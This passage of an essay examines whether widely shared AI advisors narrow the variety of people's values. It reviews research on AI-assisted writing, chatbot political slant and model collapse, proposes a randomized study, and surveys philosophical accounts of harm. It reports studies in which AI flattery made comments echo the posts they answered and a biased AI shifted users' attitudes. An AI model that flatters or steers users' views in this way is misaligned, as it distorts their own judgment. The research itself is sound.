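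An earlier experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), reported a similar effect on style among 118 Indians and Americans who wrote with AI suggestions. The two groups had differed on eight of ten values in a survey, so there were cultural differences for the suggestions to reduce.

On Reddit's largest political forum, however, comments became more ideologically divided after ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored millions of the forum's comments by how closely their wording matched that of liberal or conservative speakers in Congress. Comments by both liberal and conservative users moved further toward their own side, enough to place a typical author in the most extreme 30% of that side. Over the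 same period, comments became less toxic and less hostile.

Wang and colleagues traced the division to flattery. Comments that showed signs of AI assistance tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced the shared view when one conservative replied to another. It also softened disagreement in replies to opponents, but this effect was weaker.

The researchers compared one forum before and after an event, so other changes in the same period could have contributed. Their checks suggest that neither the 2022 American elections nor a general trend on Reddit explains the result. They also had to guess from a comment's style whether AI had helped write it. But their explanation is supported by the fact that the increase in division was concentrated among occasional users, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI help.

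The results from Reddit and from the rewriting experiment are compatible. In the experiment, GPT-4 was told to make comments constructive, whereas Reddit users could ask a chatbot for any kind of reply. The same technology can make a debate look more uniform or more divided, depending on what people ask it to do. Neither study shows whether the writers' own values changed.

### Choosing a chatbot that shares one's politics

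AI advisors narrow the spread less if people with different values choose different ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking political headlines. Each chatbot came with a list of its news sources, which included *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did most moderates, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

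Yet when He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots in a related experiment, trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared the user's politics. Both chatbots gave the correct verdict on most headlines, so they usually agreed. Two advisors with different values would not have a common answer like this to a question about family duty.

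Sorting people between advisors protects variety more when the advisors' answers are further apart. In the earlier example, a single advisor reduced the spread on the scale of family duty from 2 to 1.60. If people above the average of 5 instead consult an advisor whose answer amounts to 7, and people below it consult one whose answer amounts to 3, the spread falls only to 1.93. If the two answers are 5.5 and 4.5, it falls to 1.68, almost as low as with a single advisor. With either pair of advisors, the spread among people on the same side of the average falls by a fifth.

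So far, the leading chatbots seem to have similar political positions. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the Swedish parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), most models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, with clearly different positions on migration, crime and gender. These results show which way the models would push people, but not whether anyone's views changed.

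UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news report on a paper in *Science Advances*, describes experiments in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a biased AI. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias did not help. The report gives the direction of the shift but not its effect on how much their views varied. If people chose AI advisors with opposite slants, the same influence could keep their views apart or push them further apart.

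### The study that is missing

Nobody appears to have tracked a population's values for years and compared people who have a shared advisor with similar people who do not. The experiments on opinions and decisions measured people within minutes of a conversation, and Teng and colleagues followed up after two weeks. The Reddit data cover a longer period but consist of comments.

Computer simulations can cover any number of conversations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated people began with opinions taken from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an authority that knew what the group believed. After 200 rounds, opinions that had been split into two camps had concentrated around one view, which was sometimes extreme. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral chatbot pulled like-minded groups back from extreme positions, and a personalized one had the strongest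 effect. But the first simulation greatly simplified how people form beliefs, and the second used language models in place of people. Simulations show what could follow from certain assumptions, and only studies of real people can test those assumptions.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would not be enough, because people who are already certain are less likely to ask a chatbot. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one or not.

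Researchers could recruit a few hundred small towns and randomly assign them to three groups. Residents in the first group would get a free subscription to a popular chatbot and regular invitations to use it for personal decisions. Those in the second would get a chatbot that first asks about their values and then reasons from them. Those in the third would get a gift worth as much as the subscription. Many people in the third group would use chatbots anyway, so the study would compare heavier use with lighter use. This comparison would understate the effect of a shared advisor, but it is more realistic than asking whole towns to give up chatbots.

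Assigning whole towns would also account for influence between people. If the researchers assigned individuals instead, someone in the comparison group might pick up the chatbot's outlook from her brother in the chatbot group, and the study would underestimate the effect. Interviews with residents who never used a chatbot would show whether the influence had reached them.

Residents would answer questions about how to live, once before the subscriptions began and then yearly for perhaps five years. They would say how far a parent's needs should outweigh a career, explain why in their own words, and report what they had actually done. With permission, researchers could also compare the advice each person received with that person's earlier views, to see whether the advice was the same for everyone or followed the user's values.

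The yearly survey should ask each question twice, a few weeks apart. A person's answer reflects her values and passing influences such as her mood that day. If a chatbot only made people answer more consistently, the spread of their answers would fall even though their values had not changed. If the passing influences on the two occasions are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of answers equals the variance of people's values.

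The main result would be the change in spread in the chatbot towns minus the change in the comparison towns, since migration, television and the news could alter the spread in all the towns. Researchers should also count people with rare views. If positions follow a normal curve, a 5% fall in the spread cuts the number of people who score above 9 on the family duty scale by more than a fifth.

Such a study would have to be large. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the proportional difference between their spreads is roughly 1/√n. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance if the difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a 5% difference would therefore require about 3,100 people per group. Detecting a 2% difference, which is what the averaging formula gives if a random tenth of the population takes one piece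 of advice, would require about 19,600. More people would be needed because people in the same town tend to resemble one another, though questioning the same people repeatedly would reduce the number.

Researchers would also need to track who dropped out. If people with unusual views quit the survey, the remaining group would look more uniform even if nobody's views had changed. Researchers would also need to record which version of a model each person used, because developers replace their models often.

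If the spread fell in the towns with the ordinary chatbot but not in those with the chatbot that asked about values, the likely cause would be that the ordinary chatbot gave people the same advice. If it fell equally in both, that kind of personalization would not be a remedy. If it fell even among residents who had never used a chatbot, the effect would have reached people who never agreed to it.

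## Why each user's choice leaves out a cost to others

Even if such a study showed that shared advisors narrow a society's values, their users would have little reason to stop using them, because each bears only a tiny part of the harm. Researchers have built several models in which people who each have good reason to use AI all end up worse off. Those models concern knowledge and the quality of work, so applying them to values requires extra assumptions.

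### A gain of 10 and a cost of 20

Suppose a conversation with the shared advisor improves the user's life by 10 units. It also slightly reduces the variety of values around her, which makes life worse by 0.00002 units for each of the million people in her society, including her. She is still 9.99998 units better off.

Her conversation causes a total loss of 20 across a million people, twice what she gained. Nobody notices, because each person has lost only 0.00002. But if everyone consults the advisor, each person gains 10 from her own conversation and loses 20 from the million conversations together, which leaves her 10 worse off than if nobody had consulted it.

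| People who consult the advisor | Result for each user | Result for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 100,000 | 8 | −2 |
| 500,000 | 0 | −10 |
| 900,000 | −8 | −18 |
| 1,000,000 | −10 | – |

A user is 10 better off than a non-user, no matter how many other people ask. Someone who understood the whole table and disliked the result would still do best by asking, because she would lose 10 by not asking and gain only 0.00002.

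Asking can still make the society as a whole better off. If a woman with no one else to turn to gains 30 from a conversation, her gain exceeds the cost of 20.

### What each kind of problem requires

The example involves an externality because users ignore a cost that falls on others. An externality can exist even when everyone benefits overall. If each conversation cost each person only 0.000005, the total cost would be 5, and universal use would leave everyone 5 better off. But people who never used the AI would still lose up to 5 and get nothing in return. An externality exists as long as some people have an interest in what others value. For example, a family that keeps the Sabbath may want its children to grow up near other families who do.

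A collective-action problem exists only if each person loses more from everyone's conversations with AI than she gains from her own. People would have to value pluralism more than useful advice about care homes, careers and marriages. If only a few people cared that much, they would be worse off, but the rest would be content.

A *tipping point* is a level beyond which a change feeds on itself and becomes hard to reverse. In the example, every conversation does the same damage, but near a tipping point, a few would do most of the damage. Minority languages can decline this way. Once too few playmates speak the language, more parents stop speaking it to their children, which leaves even fewer playmates who speak it.

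Values have a tipping point only if people find a view harder to keep up when fewer others hold it. Their interest must also be in the survival of particular ways of life, since a society can lose one without much change in its overall spread of values. In the earlier family-duty example, a second conversation reduced the number of people above 9 from 6,200 per million to 890. Suppose these people needed 1,000 per million to keep their congregations open and find spouses who shared their outlook. The second conversation would take them below that number, and the view might keep declining even if nobody consulted the advisor again.

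### When AI gets worse as more people use it

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models a collective-action problem caused by the AI itself getting worse. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train a model on text written by earlier models. The more people use AI, the more such text there is.

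In the paper's "collaboration game", people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do her part herself, leave it to an AI or do nothing. In one numerical example, doing her own part costs a person 2 and produces a benefit of 4.5, or 2.25 for each partner. If both work, each ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Neither gains by doing nothing, because she would save 2 and lose 2.25.

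Using the AI costs only 1.5. When hardly anyone uses it, its work is as good as a person's, so the first user gets 3. But when a share x of the population uses it, its work is worth only 2.25 − x to each partner. Someone who switches to the AI therefore saves 0.5 and loses x, so people keep switching until x reaches 0.5.

At that point, AI work is worth 1.75 to each partner and human work is still worth 2.25, so an average partner contributes 2. A person who does her own work gets 2.25 + 2 − 2 = 2.25, and a person who uses AI gets 1.75 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.25. Neither would gain by switching, but both get less than the 2.5 they would have had without AI.

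The loss falls on the partners. A user saves 0.5, which exactly offsets the lower quality of her own work. Her partner also loses 0.5 from the lower quality but saves nothing. Since half the population uses AI, the average loss is 0.25 per person.

| Share using AI | Payoff from own work | Payoff from using AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 3.00 (for the first user) | 2.50 |
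| One eighth | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| One quarter | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| One half | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The average is highest when an eighth of the population uses AI. Some use is therefore good for the population as a whole, but people keep switching to AI until half of them use it.

Baumann and colleagues proved that AI always lowers the average payoff if people would have done the task without it and end up split between using AI and doing the work themselves. The result does not depend on exactly how the AI's quality declines. But if quality falls only slightly, everyone uses AI and may be better off. For example, the average payoff rises to 2.6 if quality falls by 0.4 at full use, instead of by 2 as in the example above. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing routine meetings.

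Habit can make the loss larger. If people use AI for everything because it is useful for routine tasks, they also use it where it leaves everyone worse off. Similarly, someone who relies on a chatbot for travel plans may come to ask it for advice about her mother. All of this depends on how fast quality declines, and the paper's numbers are only illustrations.

### When accurate advice reduces what everyone knows

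*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a loss that can occur even if the AI remains accurate. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work as well as the patient's symptoms, because the symptoms are of no use to someone who knows no medicine.

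When a person makes an effort to learn, she gets a *private signal*, which is imperfect information about her own case. The same effort also produces a *public signal*, a small addition to the general knowledge that others can use later. For example, a programmer who finds the cause of a bug can fix her program and may also post the solution online.

The public signal creates what the paper calls a learning externality. Each person's addition to general knowledge is too small to help her own decisions, so she makes only as much effort as the private signal is worth to her. An AI that gives her good advice about her own case makes the private signal less valuable, so she makes less effort and adds less to what everyone knows, though her own decision may improve.

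General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures it by its precision X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's shared estimate. If effort adds g to the precision in each period and changes in the world add d to the variance, the precision in the next period is

1 / (1/(X + g) + d)

Suppose d is 0.5 and effort adds 1 in each period. Precision that starts at 1 then stays there from period to period, because effort raises it to 2 and changes in the world bring it back to 1. If AI advice permanently halved what effort adds, to 0.5, precision would settle at about 0.78.

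Effort would then fall further, because people with less general knowledge benefit less from studying their own case, and this would reduce general knowledge again. How far general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%.

Collapse becomes possible when this elasticity is above 4. Suppose very little general knowledge is left and it then halves. Maintaining it takes a quarter of the effort it did before, while the reward for effort falls by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. If the elasticity is exactly 4, effort also falls to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the knowledge that is left. If the elasticity is higher, effort falls further, and the remaining knowledge gradually disappears.

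With an elasticity above 4, general knowledge always disappears in the long run if AI accuracy exceeds a level called the collapse threshold. Below that threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a substantial amount, while one that starts with too little loses it all. With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge gradually, without a sudden collapse.

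Nobody has measured this elasticity, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They expect it to vary between occupations, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and will keep learning even if a machine gives good answers. They also discuss evidence that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, or put the time they saved into other work that adds to public knowledge.

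In the model, better advice can also make people worse off. More accurate advice helps the people who receive it now but reduces the general knowledge available to people later. As advice improves, each further improvement helps less because fewer mistakes are left to prevent. As general knowledge becomes scarce, each further loss of it does more damage. Under the paper's assumptions, long-run welfare therefore peaks at some level of accuracy and falls beyond it. Past the collapse threshold, even excellent advice is useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

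In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that it already does, citing AlphaFold, a system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one extension of their model, AI produces a fixed amount of general knowledge, which keeps the total from falling to zero, but better personal advice still reduces the total. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that AI's contribution may instead grow as AI becomes more accurate. If it grew fast enough, better AI would increase general knowledge.

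The model also assumes that everyone is alike and learns only to make her own decisions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out people who produce and pass on knowledge for other reasons. Grandmothers, for example, have decades of experience and work for the good of their families, so they don't make less effort when younger people get advice from AI. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge above zero, though not necessarily high, because everyone else could still make less effort.

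Kallel and El Louadi add that people have often predicted that a new technology would ruin our minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Past predictions failed, which is a reason to be cautious about new ones. But the critics accept that AI may differ from writing because it can replace reasoning itself.

### One advisor or several

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a single AI that learns from everyone with several AIs that each learn from a particular group. In the model, people repeatedly move their beliefs towards those of people they know and towards the AI's output, while the AI retrains on what people believe. Everyone eventually agrees, with or without AI, and the researchers measure how far the shared belief is from the best estimate people could have made by pooling their information.

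An example with a large farming town and a small fishing village shows why a single AI does worse. Only the farmers know about the soil, and only the fishers know about the sea. As in the paper, the right answer on each subject is 1. People who know the subject start with a belief of 1, and the others start at 0. The final belief about the soil then equals the farmers' share of influence, and the final belief about the sea equals the fishers' share.

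A single AI gives a group the same share of influence on both subjects. Because the two groups' shares add up to 1, the errors on the two subjects also add up to 1. If the AI gives the fishers more weight, people's beliefs about the sea improve and their beliefs about the soil get worse by the same amount. Two local AIs avoid this trade-off because one learns about the soil only from farmers and the other about the sea only from fishers.

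The next table applies the paper's formulas to a town twice as large as the village, with links within each community three times as likely as links between the two. The single AI learns from everyone equally, and people give it a weight of 0.15. With local AIs, people give a weight of 0.2 to their own community's AI and 0.1 to the other one. Each AI's new output is an equal mix of its previous output and the beliefs it learns from.

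| | Error about the soil | Error about the sea |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| One AI that learns from everyone | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A local AI for each subject | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Here the local AIs do better on both subjects. For the general case, the researchers proved only that replacing local AIs with a single one makes beliefs worse on at least one subject. They also found that a single AI is unreliable if it retrains quickly, because it then learns from beliefs it has just influenced.

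In the knowledge-collapse model, by contrast, pooling knowledge more widely always helps. Everyone in that model learns about the same general facts, so wider pooling doesn't dilute anyone's expertise.

Hiring is an earlier example of the harm that relying on a single system can cause. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a shared hiring algorithm can reduce total welfare even if it is more accurate for each firm, because the firms then compete for the same candidates. Later work suggests the danger may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere.

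### Applying the models to values

In all these models, people benefit from using AI and ignore the damage to others. Both points readily apply when people ask AI for advice about values. Whether it is wrong to make a tiny contribution to a large loss is a separate moral question.

The damage is less certain. The largest experiment on opinions found no convergence after conversations with chatbots, and none of the models shows that advice makes people's values more alike. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) comes closest. In its model, people want different things from an AI but have to make an effort to explain what they want. If everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's preferences do, and they vary even less when preferences are harder to explain. If people can also do the task without AI, those with the most unusual preferences may choose to, which restores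 some variety.

That model doesn't depend on there being a right answer, so it fits values better. But in the model, people's output becomes more alike while their preferences stay the same. To apply it to values, we would have to add the assumption that people come to prefer what they settled for. For example, a man might send his brother a milder letter than he would have written himself, and later find that he agrees with it.

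In the collaboration game, AI's declining quality discourages some people from using it. The running case assumes that the advice stays good, so users would have no such reason to go back to asking a sister or a priest. A shared advisor could therefore spread further than AI does in the game. Because each person still gets good advice, any loss would have to come from people becoming more alike.

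The knowledge-collapse model suggests another way private advice could affect everyone. People who struggle with a decision often argue about it with their siblings and later tell friends how it turned out. If they consult a chatbot instead, others have fewer examples to learn from. In the model, though, more effort makes a single shared estimate more precise. The argument applies to pluralism only if effort also helps sustain several different views. This additional assumption is plausible, because people who have thought hard about family duty still disagree.

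The model used to compare one AI with several needs a larger change, because everyone in it ends up with the same belief even without AI, leaving no lasting variety for AI to reduce. Acemoglu and colleagues note that disagreement can persist in models where some people never fully give up their initial views. In the family-duty example, if everyone always kept a weight of 0.8 on their initial view, the spread would fall to 1.6 and stay there, however often people asked.

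The case for local AIs also depends on some people knowing the answer. The farmers know about the soil, but no group has the same kind of knowledge about how much a son owes his mother. But members of a tradition do know what it is like to live by it. An advisor that blended several traditions might describe each badly, which would be a fault even if no tradition were the right one.

A tipping point may be less likely for values than for knowledge. Robbins's argument about grandmothers also applies to values, since clergy, grandparents and novelists pass on ways of life for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove. Kallel and El Louadi criticize the knowledge-collapse model for keeping the kinds of knowledge fixed. Similarly, new ways of life may appear as old ones decline, so counting only the old ones would overstate the loss.

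The models also assume that people agree about what counts as a loss. Nobody in them benefits when general knowledge disappears. But someone who believes that a parent always comes first may be glad if the opposite view dies out. Suppose each conversation causes a loss of 0.00004 to each person in half the population and no loss to the rest. The total loss is still 20 per conversation. But once everyone has asked, each person in the first half is 30 worse off, and everyone else is 10 better off.

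That result is a conflict of interests, because half the people prefer it to a world without the advisor. It would be a collective-action problem only if people shared an interest in variety, whatever their own views, and valued it more than the advice. For example, they might all want examples of other ways of life to turn to if their own fails them.

Finally, the advice might change how much people care about variety. The models don't cover this possibility because their payoffs are fixed. Suppose that after a million conversations people care only a quarter as much about variety as they did before. Each of them is then 10 worse off than if nobody had asked, judged by their old values, but 5 better off judged by their new ones.

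## Whether there is a harm when no one is wronged

The example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 20 assumed that a less varied society is worse to live in. Even if that is true, some philosophers would not call the loss a harm, because they use that word only for losses that somebody causes wrongfully.

### Setbacks and wrongful setbacks

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about when the criminal law may interfere with what people do. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, explains that Feinberg distinguished two senses of the word. Harming someone can mean setting back her interests, which are the things she has a stake in, or it can mean wronging her. Feinberg held that only harms in both senses, or wrongful setbacks to interests, matter when a state decides whether to use force.

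Without the requirement of wrongfulness, almost anything could count as a harm. Feinberg imagined a man so frail that a sneeze could blow him over. The fall would be a real setback for the man, but he couldn't demand that the government stop other people from sneezing. Holtug (2002) argues more generally in *The harm principle* that if every bad effect on a person is a harm, a rule that lets the state prevent harm will do too little to protect liberty.

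Feinberg's definition gives an odd result in the running case. Neither the advisor nor the company wronged the users, so it implies that the users were not harmed, however much variety their society lost. It counts their neighbours as harmed only if someone violated a claim they had. Smuha's definition has the same consequence because it also requires wrongfulness. But a definition can't settle whether something bad happened. If every household in a village lawfully digs a well and the water runs out, the villagers are thirsty whether or not we call that a harm.

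*A Hybrid Account of Harm*, by Unruh, distinguishes harm, the outcome, from harming, the act. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, the broken nose is the harm and throwing the stone is the harming. We can therefore ask whether people are worse off before we look for anyone to blame. Feinberg accepted that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, although only human beings can "invade" an interest.

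Environmental lawyers have long dealt with damage that is nobody's fault. Lin (2006), in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law*, counts damage to people's interests as harm only if their community's standards treat it as significant. Nuisance law, which protects people's enjoyment of their land, already works much like this. Courts focus more on how serious the interference is than on fault, so a workshop can be a nuisance even if its owner took every precaution.

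Lin's definition leaves out the sneeze and could include a loss of pluralism. But it is weak here because a shared advisor might change the norms the definition relies on. If the advice makes people care less about variety, the community may stop counting the loss as significant. Pollution, by contrast, rarely makes people downstream care less about clean water.

To identify a setback, we also need a starting point. In Cohen's example, a man sails past a woman drowning in a lake. He does not set back her interests by turning away if we start from the moment he arrives, but perhaps he does if we start from her normal condition on firm ground. Similarly, a modern city might have lost variety since last year and still be far more varied than a village in 1700. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, would also ask whether people are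 worse off than they should be. A simpler comparison is with the society the same people would have had without the advisor, because this shows the difference the advisor makes.

### Damage that no single act does

According to *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan 1995), Feinberg also defined an *accumulative harm* as one that many people's actions cause together when no single person's action would be enough. For example, the exhaust from a city's traffic can make people ill even though one car's exhaust would not. For air pollution, Feinberg proposed that lawmakers decide how much is tolerable in total and divide that amount into shares. A factory then does wrong if it exceeds its share. Nobody has set shares for conversation with a chatbot, so no user does wrong in this way.

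The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem harder with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Nefsky retells in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch, which slightly increases the electric current running through a victim. The victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, but after a thousand notches he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much if that torturer had done nothing.

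Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what puts an act in that set if the act made no difference. The same question arises for the million users. A user who was already at 5 on the scale of family duty and heard advice of 5 did not move. Another user may have become more confident in a rare view, which added to the variety.

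The users differ from the torturers in two other ways. The torturers inflict pain on somebody else, while most of the people who lose variety are users themselves. Each user also gets advice that improves her life.

### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that cases like Parfit's are impossible, because some individual act must make a difference. Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. He says that often one act crosses a threshold and sets off all the damage. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25, and a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer, so her expected contribution is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered them one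 at a time.

In the running case, suppose a way of life collapses when too few people follow it, and each of a million people then loses 20 units. If each of a million conversations is equally likely to trigger the collapse, each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a total loss of 20 million units. The expected loss per conversation is 20 units, the same as when every conversation did equal damage.

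People sometimes know they are far from the threshold. Kagan accepts that if a customer knew 66 other people would buy chickens that day, her purchase would do no harm, since the butcher would order two crates for either 66 or 67 sales. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks appeals to expected consequences fail more widely. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his reasons, which is that stocks held in a supply chain can make it very unlikely that one purchase matters. Similarly, if 22,800 people per million hold a view that needs 1,000 holders to survive, the next conversation is almost certainly harmless, but when only 1,000 are left, a conversation with one of them could cause the view to die out.

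Kagan needs a different argument for the torturers, where the damage seems to have no threshold. Suppose we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change between two neighbouring settings. Kagan concludes that the victim felt a difference there, so at least one torturer hurt him perceptibly.

Nefsky replied that Kagan had dismissed the problem too quickly. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky exposed serious flaws in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion was false. Gunnemyr argues that, on the best theories of vagueness, every such case has a threshold, but people may be unable to perceive it. For example, a row of paint samples can run from red to orange although each sample looks just like the next. Someone naming the colours has to stop saying "red" somewhere, even if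 she sees no change there.

This dispute matters less for values than for pain. It depends on assuming that a difference matters only if people can feel it, and Kagan allows that other parts of a good life may get worse without anyone noticing. If variety is good for people at all, it is probably one of those parts. A boy with slightly fewer examples of devoted sons around him has lost something without feeling it.

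On Kagan's reasoning, a user who gains 10 from a conversation and causes an expected loss of 20 should not have asked, while one who gains 30 and causes the same expected loss should have. But doing something one should not do is different from wronging someone. The first user did not violate anyone's claim, so nobody has a complaint against her.

Nefsky looks for a reason to act that does not depend on making a difference. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives each man only an extra drop. Nefsky argues in her doctoral thesis, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that a person can still help to relieve the men's thirst. Asker (2023) objects in *The problem of collective impact* that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards.

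People might also share responsibility for what they do together. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, holds people accountable for a joint project when each intends to play a part in it. Chatbot users have no joint project, just as drivers don't set out together to warm the climate. For such uncoordinated harms, Kahn's *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* defends a duty to help create institutions that can prevent them. A user could fulfil that duty while still asking a chatbot about her mother.

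Unlike any one of its users, the company can make a large difference by itself, because it decides how one advisor will answer a million people. Parfit's puzzle therefore does not excuse the company. But the company still wrongs nobody unless people have a claim to the variety it reduces.

### Damage to a culture

In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), the philosopher Andrew Kernohan extended the idea of accumulative harm from air pollution to culture. Kernohan argued that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what. This "cultural pollution" damages people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is good, and it is hard to notice because its sources are diffuse.

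Kernohan pointed out that people could question any one of the beliefs they grew up with, but not all of them. Likewise, a user might doubt the advisor's assumption that duty and career need balancing if she notices it, but she can't check everything the advisor takes for granted. If most people around her have heard the same advice, they are less likely to point out what she missed.

A critical notice of the book, *Andrew Kernohan Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (2000), finds its analysis convincing only for groups that can close themselves off from the rest of a liberal society, because elsewhere people meet others who challenge their assumptions. A shared AI advisor might challenge the assumptions of someone in a closed sect but make such challenges rarer in an open city.

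Kernohan's argument shows how a culture can harm people even though no single act does, but not that a loss of variety is such a harm. He wanted the state to promote equality, which would reduce the variety of values by making contempt for some groups less common.

### Who loses

If variety is worth having, people with unusual values have the most to lose. A woman who lives by a strict duty to her parents has an interest in the company of others who share it, as friends, as possible spouses and as examples for her children. In the earlier table, two conversations cut the number of people above 9 from 22,800 per million to 890. Those who drifted away agreed to the conversations that changed them, but their consent did not waive the interest of those who stayed. Still, the setback to those who stayed is similar to a chess club's when its members take up bridge, and they may have no complaint,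 since nobody owes them company.

People who never use the advisor have an interest in hearing a range of views from the people around them. A man who asks three friends who use it about his mother's care may now get much the same answer from each. He didn't agree to this, so he hasn't waived that interest. He may also gain if his friends now know more about paid care, and the gain could be greater than the loss.

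In the previous section's example, the user accepted that the advice might change her own mind, but almost all of the 20 units she lost came from conversations that other people agreed to. Perhaps by asking for advice she accepts that others may ask too, as a driver accepts other people's traffic. That would be a fair reply to a complaint about the other users, but it would not reduce her loss.

Children have an interest in seeing several ways of life before they choose their own, and they cannot waive it. The same seems true of people not yet born, but their case is harder because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose the advice leads a man to take the job abroad, where he meets his wife and they have a daughter. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) defends the view that someone suffers a harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise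 would have. That is hard to say of the daughter, who would not exist without the advice. The loss of diversity makes more sense as a setback to an interest shared by whoever lives in the society, because such an interest does not depend on which people are born.

### Why variety might be worth keeping

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that because people make mistakes, a society needs different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions. For example, nobody can be sure in advance what it is like to give up a career for a parent, but people can learn from those who try it. Mill also said that people, like plants, can't all thrive in the same climate. He thought that people develop judgment by making choices, and that someone who lets the world choose her plan of life needs only the ability to imitate.

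This last reason could count for or against a shared advisor. A user who argues with the advisor may exercise her judgment more than someone who simply follows family custom, but a user who adopts its recommendation without looking at the reasons exercises her judgment less.

Variety also helps people find mistakes. Suppose five siblings have to decide whether their father can live safely at home. Each judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and they go with the majority. An advisor is right 80% of the time. In the middle row of the table, each sibling is equally likely to copy the advisor or use her own judgment.

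| | Each sibling is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the advisor | 70% | 84% |
| Each has an even chance of copying it | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone copies it | 80% | 80% |

As the siblings rely more on the advisor, each becomes more accurate, but the family as a whole becomes less accurate. When they judge separately, three who are right can outvote two who are wrong, but nobody corrects a mistake that all five copied from the advisor. In *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, Brown makes the same point about errors that language models share. Sourati (2026) warns that reliance on the same models could weaken collective intelligence by making people's reasoning more alike.

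The effect has limits. If the advisor were right 90% of the time, the siblings would do better to copy it. If they had all learned about dementia from the same television programme, they might share its errors without any AI. The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer, and the question of what they owe their father may not have one. On that question, Mill's argument about experiments is more useful, because people can learn from how others live without agreeing on one answer.

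Mill thought that uniformity was bad and that people should resist it by persuasion and by living differently. But his harm principle, which Cohen quotes, allows society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. His argument against uniformity therefore does not justify forcing people to give up an advisor without a further argument that their conversations with it harm others in his sense.

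### Free steps to a less varied society

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. He asked readers to imagine any distribution of wealth they considered fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The result is less equal, but the fans chose to pay, and everyone who stayed home has as much as before. To preserve the original distribution, the state would have to keep interfering with how people spend their money.

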